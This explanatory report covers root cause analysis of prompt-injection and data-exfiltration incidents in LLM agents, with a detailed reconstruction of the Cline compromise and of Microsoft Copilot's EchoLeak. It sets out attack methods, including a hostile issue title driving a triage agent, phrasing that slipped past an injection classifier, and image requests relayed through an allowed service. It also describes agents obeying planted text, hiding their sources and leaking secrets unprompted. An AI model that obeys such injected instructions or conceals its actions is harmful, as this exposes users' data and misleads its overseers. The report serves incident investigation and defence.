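# Root cause analysis of prompt injection and data exfiltration in LLM agents

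## What an investigator of an agent incident has to explain

Root cause analysis establishes why an incident happened so that an organisation can keep it from happening again. Security and operations teams have long applied it to servers, networks and ordinary software, and they now also have to apply it to AI agents, which read email, web pages and source code on a person's behalf and act on what they read. These agents sometimes pass private data to people who have no right to it, which security specialists call exfiltration. One common explanation is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions where the model will read them and the model follows them. But an agent can also leak data by mistake, and the leaked data may look much the same either way.

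### One run of an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a series of steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to list the morning's emails that need a reply. The model only takes in and produces text, so it relies on ordinary code around it, known as scaffolding, to open the inbox. The scaffolding combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools into a single input. The model responds with a tool call to fetch the unread messages. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the text of the messages to the input. The model then uses everything it has received so far to produce its next output, which may be another tool call, such as one to look up an earlier exchange with the same sender, or the finished list. If the developer has provided for it, the system also keeps a trajectory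 log, a step-by-step record of what the agent observed, reasoned and did.

Scaffolding can itself cause failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages from the terminal.

The critical moment for security is when the text of the emails enters the model's input. A conventional mail program only displays that text, but a language model has learned to follow instructions in natural language, and the emails and the user's request are both natural language in the same input. Scaffolding can label the emails as untrusted. Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool results. However, the model learns this ranking as a tendency and may depart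 from it.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, an early statement of the problem, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that connecting a model to outside sources blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing untrusted text becomes comparable to running untrusted code. Their demonstrations included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

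### Direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who usually wants to get around the model's content restrictions or extract the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and places hostile instructions in content the agent is likely to read, so the user is typically the victim.

Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can publish a web page and promote it with search-engine optimisation, or send the target an email. A short first instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. An attacker can also trick users into copying text from a website and pasting it into the chat. The hostile text then arrives in the user's own message and the log resembles that of a direct injection, which makes this route difficult to investigate.

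Many agents store notes or documents for use in later sessions, so hostile content that gets into this store (memory poisoning) can take effect long after it arrived. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injection could persist across sessions if the model copied it into memory. The log of the run that did the damage may then show only a routine read from memory. To find out where the text came from, the investigator also needs the log of the earlier session, which may no longer exist.

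### Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and incidents

Public reports about agents often use the same alarming words for quite different things. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or that some event may trigger by accident. It defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or violates the law or security policy, or imminently threatens to do either.

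A researcher's demonstration falls between the two. It shows that a weakness can be exploited under conditions the researcher chose. In the GitLost case, for example, the security company Noma disclosed on 7 July 2026 that an outsider could extract data from private code repositories by posting a single crafted issue (a public bug report or request) in a public one (SiliconANGLE, *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). The weakness was in a GitHub feature that lets an AI agent handle repository tasks. Academic teams run broader exercises of this kind. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues tested agents in a live laboratory environment, giving them persistent memory, email accounts and file access.

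The "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, by contrast, had real victims. Attackers phished maintainers of packages on npm, a widely used registry of JavaScript code, and spread malware that prompted the AI agents on victims' machines to help steal credentials. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes it as one of the first attacks to use local agents this way.

The cause of a real incident is harder to establish than the cause of a staged attack. A researcher who stages an attack wrote the hostile text and can run the test again, while an investigator of a real incident may not know whether there was any hostile text.

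### The ordinary postmortem

Organisations that run large computer systems already have a routine for explaining failures. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what engineers did to resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Data loss of any kind is a common trigger for a postmortem. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause is deep enough.

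Under the NIST guidance, investigators should determine the sequence of events and the assets involved in each event, try to identify the vulnerabilities and threat actors that played a direct or indirect part, and then look for "underlying or systemic root causes". An after-action report documents the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

Many engineering teams keep these reviews blameless, assuming that the people involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* emphasizes how someone came to make a mistake rather than who made it. A practical reason for this is that people who expect punishment tend to keep problems to themselves.

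"Root cause" and "contributing factor" are both looser terms than they sound. The NIST guidance's glossary defines "incident", "threat" and "vulnerability" but not "root cause", and Google uses the term freely in both singular and plural. In practice, a root cause is a condition deep enough in the system that correcting it should prevent similar incidents. A contributing factor is a condition that helped an incident happen but was not sufficient to cause it. For example, an attacker steals files after an employee enters a password on a fake login page. The company does not require a second form of authentication, and the account has access to far more files than the job needs. Each of these conditions contributes to the theft. An investigator's choice of root cause among them depends partly on what the organisation is able and willing to change.

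### What agents add

Agents complicate this routine because their behaviour varies, the causes of a failure are spread across several components, and harmful input can look like ordinary text.

A misconfigured server will usually fail again under the same conditions, so engineers can confirm a diagnosis by reproducing the failure. But an agent can behave differently on the same input, for reasons that include random sampling in the model and changes in the systems around it. It may act on a hostile email in one run and ignore it in the next, so a failed attempt to reproduce a leak does not rule out the email as the cause. *Phishing the agent* describes Okta's tests of social engineering and both forms of injection on agents built with OpenClaw. Some agents refused, some revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files, and one would not answer even basic questions. The tests covered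 several underlying models and many kinds of prompt, so they illustrate unpredictability in general but do not measure how much one agent varies on one input.

Causes can also lie in several components, which different organisations may control. Ezell and colleagues consider an agent that sends a user's sensitive information to a third party after a prompt injection. This happens partly because a web page contains malicious text and partly because the system does not adequately filter its inputs. Blocking the agent from known malicious sites would address the first cause and better filtering would address the second, and different companies may be responsible for these fixes.

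The harmful input may contain nothing that a conventional security tool would recognise as malicious. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the GitLost attack used plain-English instructions in the body of an issue, and the agent pasted private content into a public comment. EchoLeak, an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, similarly began with an email. The same request to forward a file can be routine from a colleague with a right to the file but hostile from a stranger. An investigator therefore has to establish who wrote the request and what authority that person had, which can rarely be determined from the text alone.

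### Leaks without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. After failing to find its configuration file, the assistant read all of the computer's environment variables, where developers often store credentials, and leaked what it found. The report's headline refers to production passwords and human-resources tokens, and to ten sessions in which the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files. That much repetition suggests a standing condition, such as credentials within easy reach of the agent, more than a single unlucky choice. According to the headline, the assistant also admitted to the leak. The admission is itself model output, so an investigator would still need to check it against the log.

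In a larger case, the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories in September 2026. They came from developers at over 300 organisations and included billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but could not attach an image, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory and recorded the agent's reasoning, so this explanation is better supported than one inferred from the leaked files alone. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to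 an employee's personal account, which checks on the company's own repositories did not cover.

Sometimes the cause lies in the scaffolding rather than in the model's decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers approve a command once and skip the question in future. It stores these approvals in a local settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that secrets in that file ended up in public repositories. The security firm Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets in such files, and another 1,160 in places such as version histories and stored chat transcripts. An investigator who examined only the model's choices could miss this cause.

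It is hard to say how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of which involved no external attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems and defined the category itself. Its count includes operational damage as well as leaks, so the figures show that such cases are numerous but not what share of all agent incidents they make up.

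Investigators may overlook incidents that have no attacker. NIST's definition of a vulnerability explicitly includes accidental triggers, yet all seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues list involve an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* makes a similar complaint about catalogues of agent-specific threats, and argues that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026 assume an adversary. However, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now includes agents whose behaviour drifts without an attacker's active control.

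An investigator therefore first has to determine whether error, injection or poisoning caused the incident. If it was injection, there should be hostile text in something the agent read during the run. If it was poisoning, the cause should be traceable through the agent's memory to an earlier session. Error is the hardest to establish because the investigator needs some confidence that no hostile text was present, which an incomplete log cannot provide. The cause also determines which fixes could help. A better filter for malicious instructions would not have prevented the screenshot leak, but a way to attach images or a block on creating public repositories might have.

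Investigators who agree on the type of incident can still disagree about its cause. Published work offers three answers. The first is that the cause is the point where the hostile text entered the system. The second is that it is the decision in the agent's run that, if made differently, would have changed the outcome. The third is that it is the chain of design choices, circumstances and organisational failures that led to both the text's entry and the decision.

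## The Cline compromise of February 2026, reconstructed from public records

On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. The theft probably began when a hostile instruction in the title of a bug report reached an AI agent that Cline's maintainers used to sort such reports. The company, the researcher who had warned it weeks earlier and an outside investigator each published an account. The three agree about the flaw and most of the dates, but differ in how much they claim to know about how the attacker got in. The company's first inquiry reached a wrong conclusion, which left the credential working.

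### How an issue title could lead to a release

Cline is available as a code editor extension and as a command-line program, which the company distributes through the npm registry. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an automated workflow to their GitHub repository to save themselves some work. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Anthropic's model Claude to analyse the issue and respond. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), by Saoud Rizwan, describe the design in much the same way.

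Anyone with a GitHub account could write part of the agent's instructions by opening an issue, because the workflow copied each issue's title into the model's prompt. The scaffolding inserted the title before the agent made any tool call, so it did not get the low priority that an instruction hierarchy gives to tool results.

The agent also had more tools than the job needed. It could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web, but Khan thinks it only needed to read files and make the necessary GitHub calls. With a shell, an agent that followed instructions in a malicious title could download and run a stranger's code before the model could inspect it.

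Cline had limited the triage workflow's permissions to reading the repository and writing to issues, and the only secret the workflow could access directly was the key for using Claude. However, GitHub caches files for automated jobs to reuse, and the triage workflow shared this cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled a triage run could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to load, and the nightly job had access to publishing credentials. According to Khan, a change to GitHub's cache policy in November 2025 had made this kind of tampering much easier.

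The nightly credentials were as powerful as the production ones. On the two stores that carry the editor extension, a publishing token covers all of a publisher's extensions, and Cline released its nightly and production versions under one publisher identity. On npm, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But a thief with the nightly token could publish without that approval, because it was only a step in Cline's own release process.

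### January: a private report and a hostile issue

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, messaged the company's chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in response to the last email. Cline confirms that it did not address the report until Khan went public.

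Khan had tested the flaw in a public copy of the repository, so from 2 January anyone could read his test issues, including the instructions he had written for the agent. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that an account whose name closely resembled that of GitHub's own automation account began trying similar techniques on 26 January. The account also used a different weakness to target a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

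At 03:39 UTC on 28 January, the account copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened issue 8904 on the original, with a hostile instruction in the title. About five minutes after that, the issue was retitled "user error" and closed. The account opened and closed further test issues until 31 January.

Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release runs failed at the final clean-up step, which produced no output. Khan recognised this as a trace of an open-source tool he had written to demonstrate cache tampering, and concluded that someone had altered Cline's cache, possibly with his tool.

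### February: disclosure and an incomplete fix

Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to rotate its publishing credentials, revoking the old tokens and issuing new ones. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the extension stores. He forwarded this to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had completed a full rotation and that "No action is required by Cline users."

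Cline had some grounds for this. It had audited every release on its three distribution channels between 21 December and 9 February, and found that each extension release matched a tagged version in the repository and all 41 npm versions were consistent with the source code. The audit was a reasonable way to check for unauthorised releases, but it could not rule out a stolen token, because theft leaves no trace among the releases until someone uses the token to publish.

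Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token during the rotation, so the exposed one remained active. They then checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed none active. Cline later established that this page did not list the exposed token at all, so it would have shown no active tokens whether or not the rotation had worked. The anonymous email, which was specific about npm, was evidence that the rotation had failed. Cline later wrote to Khan that it should have investigated his warnings more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

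*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a secondary account by the security vendor grith, wrongly says that Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February and rotated again. Cline told Khan on 17 February that the exposed token had remained active until that day. Cline's version is more reliable because Cline had access to the token records and was admitting an error. The token was also used to publish on 17 February, which would have been impossible if Cline had revoked it on 11 February.

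### The unauthorised release

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program itself was identical to the previous release, but the publisher had added one installation step that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on the user's machine.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that it came from an ordinary user account and lacked the cryptographic record that ties a package to the system that built it. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 19:30, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the company's official advisory. The unauthorised version had been live for about eight hours, and Likhith puts its downloads at about 4,000. The number of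 people affected is unknown. Automated build systems also download packages, so the download count does not support the claim of 4,000 "developer machines" in grith's headline.

Cline rated the incident low in severity and said that its editor extensions were unaffected. Henrik Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, also considered the impact low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and installing it did not start its background service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

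Bargury thought the severity was the highest possible because whoever held the token could have sent malware to the same users who received version 2.3.0. The other side gave a lower rating based on the harm that version actually did, which was small.

### Three accounts of the way in

Cline is the only first-hand source for the failed token rotation, and its account of that failure is detailed and unflattering. The *Postmortem* is less direct about how the attacker got in. It explains what an attacker could have done through the triage workflow, then reports that a third party used the token that was still active.

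When Khan described the failed nightly runs, he wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had come in through the triage workflow, though he called it the most obvious path. His caution was reasonable, because any workflow in a GitHub repository can write to the repository's cache, so signs of tampering do not identify which workflow the attacker used. After the unauthorised release, he added that the publisher was presumably someone who had exploited the same flaw. The release showed that somebody had the npm token, but not how they had obtained it.

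Bargury recovered the most important evidence missing from Khan's account, issue 8904, which had disappeared from GitHub. He found its original title, author and creation time in GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site. The issue was created 12 days before Khan's public disclosure, so the attacker could not have learned of the flaw from that post. Bargury concluded that the attacker had been following Khan's public activity and copied his test. The hostile title used the same made-up package name as some of Khan's test issues, which makes an independent discovery unlikely.

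In his report, Bargury then attributed the whole sequence to the account's owner with high confidence, from the copied test to the theft of the credentials and the release of 17 February, but the evidence is not equally strong for every step. He had investigated the case with Raptor, an AI security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code, and he published the session logs. A table in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), from the day before the report, rates each claim separately. Confidence is high that the account opened the issue, medium that its owner found the flaw through Khan's test, and low that the same account published the package, because no direct evidence connected the two. The report's material on New Relic helps to show what sort of person ran the account (Bargury thinks a bug hunter), but it has no bearing on who used the token three weeks later, so the low rating is more defensible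 for that last step.

The date of the theft is a smaller problem. Bargury dates the compromise of the credentials to the minute the issue was opened, but by his own description the secrets leaked only when the nightly workflow loaded the altered cache. Khan puts that job at about 2 a.m. UTC, so the next scheduled run was almost a day after the issue was opened.

The events between the issue and the theft are also inferred. The hostile title led to a script that the account's owner had since deleted. Bargury writes that he could not recover it, but his list of indicators marks a copy as recovered. Neither he nor Khan cites a log of the triage run, which could show whether Claude followed the instruction. The case for the triage agent as the entry point is still strong. Someone wrote an issue tailored to this flaw, signs of tampering appeared three days later in the workflow that the flaw exposed,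 and a token of the kind held there was later misused. But the case is circumstantial, and a second intruder who exploited the same flaw would have left much the same public evidence.

### A suspect who was the reporter

Bargury's investigation also made errors. In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, he wrote that Raptor had identified the malicious account and the hostile issue within five minutes, and those findings held up. But an earlier draft of the forensic report had also assigned medium confidence to the hypothesis that Khan himself operated the attacking account, based on similar timing, technique and cleanup. It had assigned high confidence to the hypothesis that the whole attack was a controlled demonstration.

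Khan then told Bargury that two of the test accounts in the case were his but the attacking account was not. The revised table in the *Claude Code transcript* lists the conclusion that Khan was not the attacker as high confidence, with his denial as the reason. Nothing else Bargury published contradicts the denial. An attacker who copied Khan's test would also look like him, which would explain the resemblance that had counted against him.

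The draft also wrongly listed a server address from one of Khan's tests among the attacker's traces. Bargury remembered the address from Khan's post and asked about it, and Raptor then traced it to a test Khan had made on 2 January. A second address did belong to the attacking account, which had used it in its own repository on 26 January, two days before turning to Cline. That address shows what the account was experimenting with at the time, but not where Cline's credentials went.

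### What Khan's reproduction establishes

Khan tested the first step of the attack chain in his own copy of the repository. He used his own Claude API key and changed Cline's workflow only slightly, to produce more detailed logs. In every attempt, the model followed the instruction in the issue title and ran the code it pointed to. Khan does not say how many attempts he made, so the test gives no reliable success rate, but it shows that the flaw was real and that the model's compliance was not a rare accident. The test is also more relevant to the later attack than most reproductions would be, because the attacker seems to have reused Khan's wording.

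Khan reproduced the initial execution but did not continue the attack through Cline's cache to its publishing credentials. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, he stressed that he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's own repository. He based his account of the later steps on how GitHub's cache works, Cline's published configuration and his experience with the same technique elsewhere. This is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it does not settle whether Claude obeyed issue 8904 on 28 January, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs.

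### The remedies each party named

Cline announced some of its changes in its messages to Khan and in the advisory. grith lists others from the post-mortem, including the outside audits. The draft forensic report in Bargury's session log also contains recommendations.

| Party | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Khan | Take the shell and editing tools away from the triage agent. Use no cache in workflows that can reach production credentials. Publish nightly versions under separate names and from a separate account. Users should turn off automatic updates until Cline confirms a fix. |
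| Cline | Remove the triage workflows, and the cache from publishing workflows. Publish to npm with short-lived credentials. Verify credential rotations. Set up a disclosure process with response deadlines. Commission outside audits. |
| Bargury's draft, in *Claude Code transcript* | Keep unsanitised outside text out of prompts. Respond promptly to security reports. Audit workflows for exposed secrets. Limit what each credential can do. |
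| Plate | Disable publishing with long-lived tokens. Users should check whether a new version lacks the usual record of its origin. |
| Likhith | Wait a couple of days before adopting new package versions. Watch for releases that bypass the normal build system. |

Likhith's employer sells tools for both measures in the last row, though its early alarm on 17 February is some evidence that the second measure works.

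The remedies apply to different contributing factors, and several could have prevented the release on their own, without relying on the model to recognise a hostile instruction. If the agent had lacked a shell and editing tools, a model that obeyed the title could have done much less. If the nightly job had ignored the cache, the attacker would have had no path from the triage run to the npm token. Successfully rotating the token would have stopped the release even after the theft.

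Accounts of the attack disagree about one remedy, npm's "trusted publishing", because they disagree about whether Cline was already using it. Under trusted publishing, a build system proves its identity with a short-lived credential and needs no stored token. grith writes that Cline was not using the associated proof of origin at the time and that adopting trusted publishing would have prevented the attack by itself. The advisory's statement that npm publishing "now uses" it could also mean that Cline was not using it before the attack. But Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases had come through trusted publishing, and Plate infers from the registry's metadata that Cline had enabled it without disabling the older tokens. Likhith's "all" may be too broad, since Khan found a stored npm token among the nightly job's secrets. If Plate is right, Cline had already adopted trusted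 publishing, and the attacker succeeded because the older tokens still worked.

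## Exploits disclosed in deployed assistants and what the disclosures leave out

Much of the evidence about the Cline compromise comes from the public history of an open-source project. Commercial assistants run on their vendors' servers and have no such history, so outsiders learn about their flaws mainly from the researchers who find them and the vendors who fix them. Neither has to publish everything. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a stranger extract an organisation's data by sending an employee one email.

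### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who can't question Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with confidential files.

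Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's own account of the attack.

The team first had to make Copilot retrieve the team's email. A message on one subject would match few questions, so they wrote a long one with sections on many routine office subjects. They expected Copilot to index each section separately, but this was a guess from common designs, since they did not know how Copilot's search worked. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

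Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers wrote an email whose instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant, and the classifier let it through.

The instructions made Copilot include a link to the attacker's server in its answer. The link's address contained the most sensitive information in the model's input, so anyone who clicked it would send that information to the attacker. Copilot removes external links from its answers, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation Copilot uses.

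The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. The filter missed this too, but the browser blocked the request. The content security policy of Copilot's web page lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. Several Microsoft services were, and some of them would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did it without that condition. The browser could therefore send its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker.

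Copilot could also have exposed the attack by citing the email as a source, but the email included an instruction telling its recipient not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to open or click anything. In EchoLeak the victim still had to ask Copilot a question. Goldman, who interviewed Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background and acts on the malicious message during that scan. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. If Ravia is right, the leak could happen long after the email arrived, and an investigator would have to look for the question as well as the email. The question would also affect what leaked, because the attack could reach only what was in the model's input at the time,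 such as the chat history and the files Copilot had just retrieved.

Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside the organisation should not control what happens to internal files. Ravia considers such a violation a better warning sign than the email's wording, which could pass for a request to a colleague. Gruss blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted data, much as Greshake and colleagues did in 2023. But the attack also depended on two conventional faults, an incomplete link filter and a list of approved domains that was too broad. Microsoft could have fixed either one without changing how the model treats instructions.

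### What Microsoft changed, and who was affected

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. He thought the delay was unusually long and attributed it partly to the novelty of the flaw and the time Microsoft took to involve the right teams. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the completed fix to May, so Goldman's figure of five months seems to run to 11 June, when Microsoft and Aim announced the flaw.

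Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. The advisory gives no details of the fix.

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, and that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content. The stripping applies to the model's input, so it is unclear whether Microsoft also repaired the output filter that failed in Ravia's account or stopped the Teams service from fetching outside addresses.

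The paper is a convenient summary, but it adds little independent evidence, and its recommendations are better read as proposals than as results. Reddy and Gujral state that they used only public data and ran no experiments. Yet they say the ticks in their table of eight defences show "full coverage in our tests", although the caption calls the table theoretical. They also write that separating trusted from untrusted text in the model's input could have blocked EchoLeak, but their table marks that defence as failing against zero-click exfiltration.

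Aim and Microsoft both reported that no customers were affected. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). These findings are not independent, since Ravia writes only that Aim knew of no affected customers and cites Microsoft for the firmer statement that there were none. Microsoft's claim is plausible because the zero-click requests would have passed through its own services, which put it in a good position to check. But outsiders cannot verify the claim, because Microsoft's advisory does not explain which logs it searched or how far back they went.

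It is also unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. However, Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which could imply that other configurations were safer. If so, a customer's settings could have been a contributing factor.

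Microsoft scored the severity of the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NIST scored it 7.5. According to the GCVE record, Microsoft judged that the harm could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might also alter some data. NIST accepted neither point. The first disagreement is essentially about whether Copilot and the files it reads belong to one security domain, which also matters when deciding where the failure occurred.

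### Later cases

In April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported Capsule Security's findings on two agent-building products, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explained how the attacks worked. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) described a case in which a cloud provider itself sent the injected instructions.

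| Product | Entry route | Data sought | Exit route | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email from outside | Anything in the model's input | Image request through a Microsoft service | Fix on Microsoft's servers, short advisory |
| Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Customer data | Email to the attacker | Patch, catalogue entry with a score of 7.5 |
| Agentforce | Public form for sales enquiries | Records of sales leads | Email | Patch |
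| Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool | Error response from the provider | User and computer details, the agent's own instructions | Address given in the response | Promise to stop sending such prompts |

In the first three cases, the hostile text arrived through a channel meant for outside messages. A company cannot close its sales form to strangers without defeating the form's purpose. The data could then leave through an ordinary product feature, such as sending email or displaying an image.

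Attacks on Salesforce's Agentforce have sent data out by different routes while exploiting the same general weakness. In September 2025 The Hacker News reported that Noma, which later disclosed GitLost, had placed instructions in a field of a similar sales form and sent data to a Salesforce-related destination. Capsule's attack in April 2026 used email. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in September 2026 researchers extracted customer records through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

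Copilot has a similar history. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that also start from emails. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the successor to the team that found EchoLeak. The recurrence suggests that the vendors closed particular routes without solving the underlying problem, though this is hard to confirm without details of the fixes.

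The Alibaba case began when a developer's ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool started to return errors. Some of the errors contained a long request for the AI agent to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's own instructions, among other things. The developer verified the server's certificate and got the same response from a different program, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user could not reproduce the response.

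Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text as a measure against suspected automated abuse. The trigger remains unclear, because the company blamed a high rate of requests but the developer received the text after a single request with the right identifier. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had returned the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any. The certificate showed that the response came from the provider, but the response included a request for information that the queries did not need. An agent that trusted everything from a verified service could have sent that information.

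Some attacks on agents involve no hostile text. Manifold Security reported one against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The assistant did not check whether a click was genuine, so another browser extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The fault was in the scaffolding, and an investigator who searched the model's input for injected instructions would find only a legitimate built-in task. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped this finding with three others, all published within about ten days, and argued that the four shared one flaw. That description is too broad to serve as a diagnosis.

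Constantin's group also included an attack through poisoned memory. A month later Microsoft fixed another flaw of this kind in Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the security company Varonis combined malicious web addresses with persistent memory poisoning. The researchers found the weakness partly by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself.

### What the advisories omit

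Microsoft's advisories for these flaws are brief and formulaic. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June for another Copilot flaw, has the same title as the EchoLeak advisory and the same assurance that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the problem. The catalogue entry for Copilot Studio, GCVE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), is even less informative. It describes an exposure of sensitive information to an unauthenticated attacker, without mentioning prompts or forms. It dates from 22 January 2026, almost three months before the press reports explained how the attack worked. A customer who read it in February could not have known from it to check what people had typed into the company's forms.

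The advisories also leave out the prompts that pass between the first hostile instruction and the leak. These matter most when an attack unfolds in stages. In Reprompt, another attack on Copilot, the first prompt made the assistant collect further commands from the attacker's server. That prompt therefore could not show an investigator what data the attacker was taking, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance.

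Disclosures also usually omit the model's reasoning. Even Ravia's unusually full report describes the email and Copilot's output, but not how the model came to treat a message for an employee as its own task. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model mistook the email for the user's request or simply followed the most specific instructions in its input. The answer could affect which kind of training would help.

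Researchers sometimes repeat their attack to infer how the vendor fixed the flaw. One team that had attacked an agent built in Copilot Studio reported in a separate Cloud Security Alliance article that Microsoft issued a fix within two months without giving the specifics. The original injections no longer worked, and the team's tests suggested that Microsoft was mainly using a classifier to block them. Such tests cannot show whether a reworded attack would succeed, and EchoLeak had got past a classifier through careful wording.

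Vendors have reasons to describe a fix only briefly. A detailed description can help attackers look for ways around it, and customers of a cloud service do not have to install anything. Without the details, though, an outside investigator cannot tell which contributing factor the vendor removed, or whether a later leak in the same product has the same cause.

### Tests that become incidents

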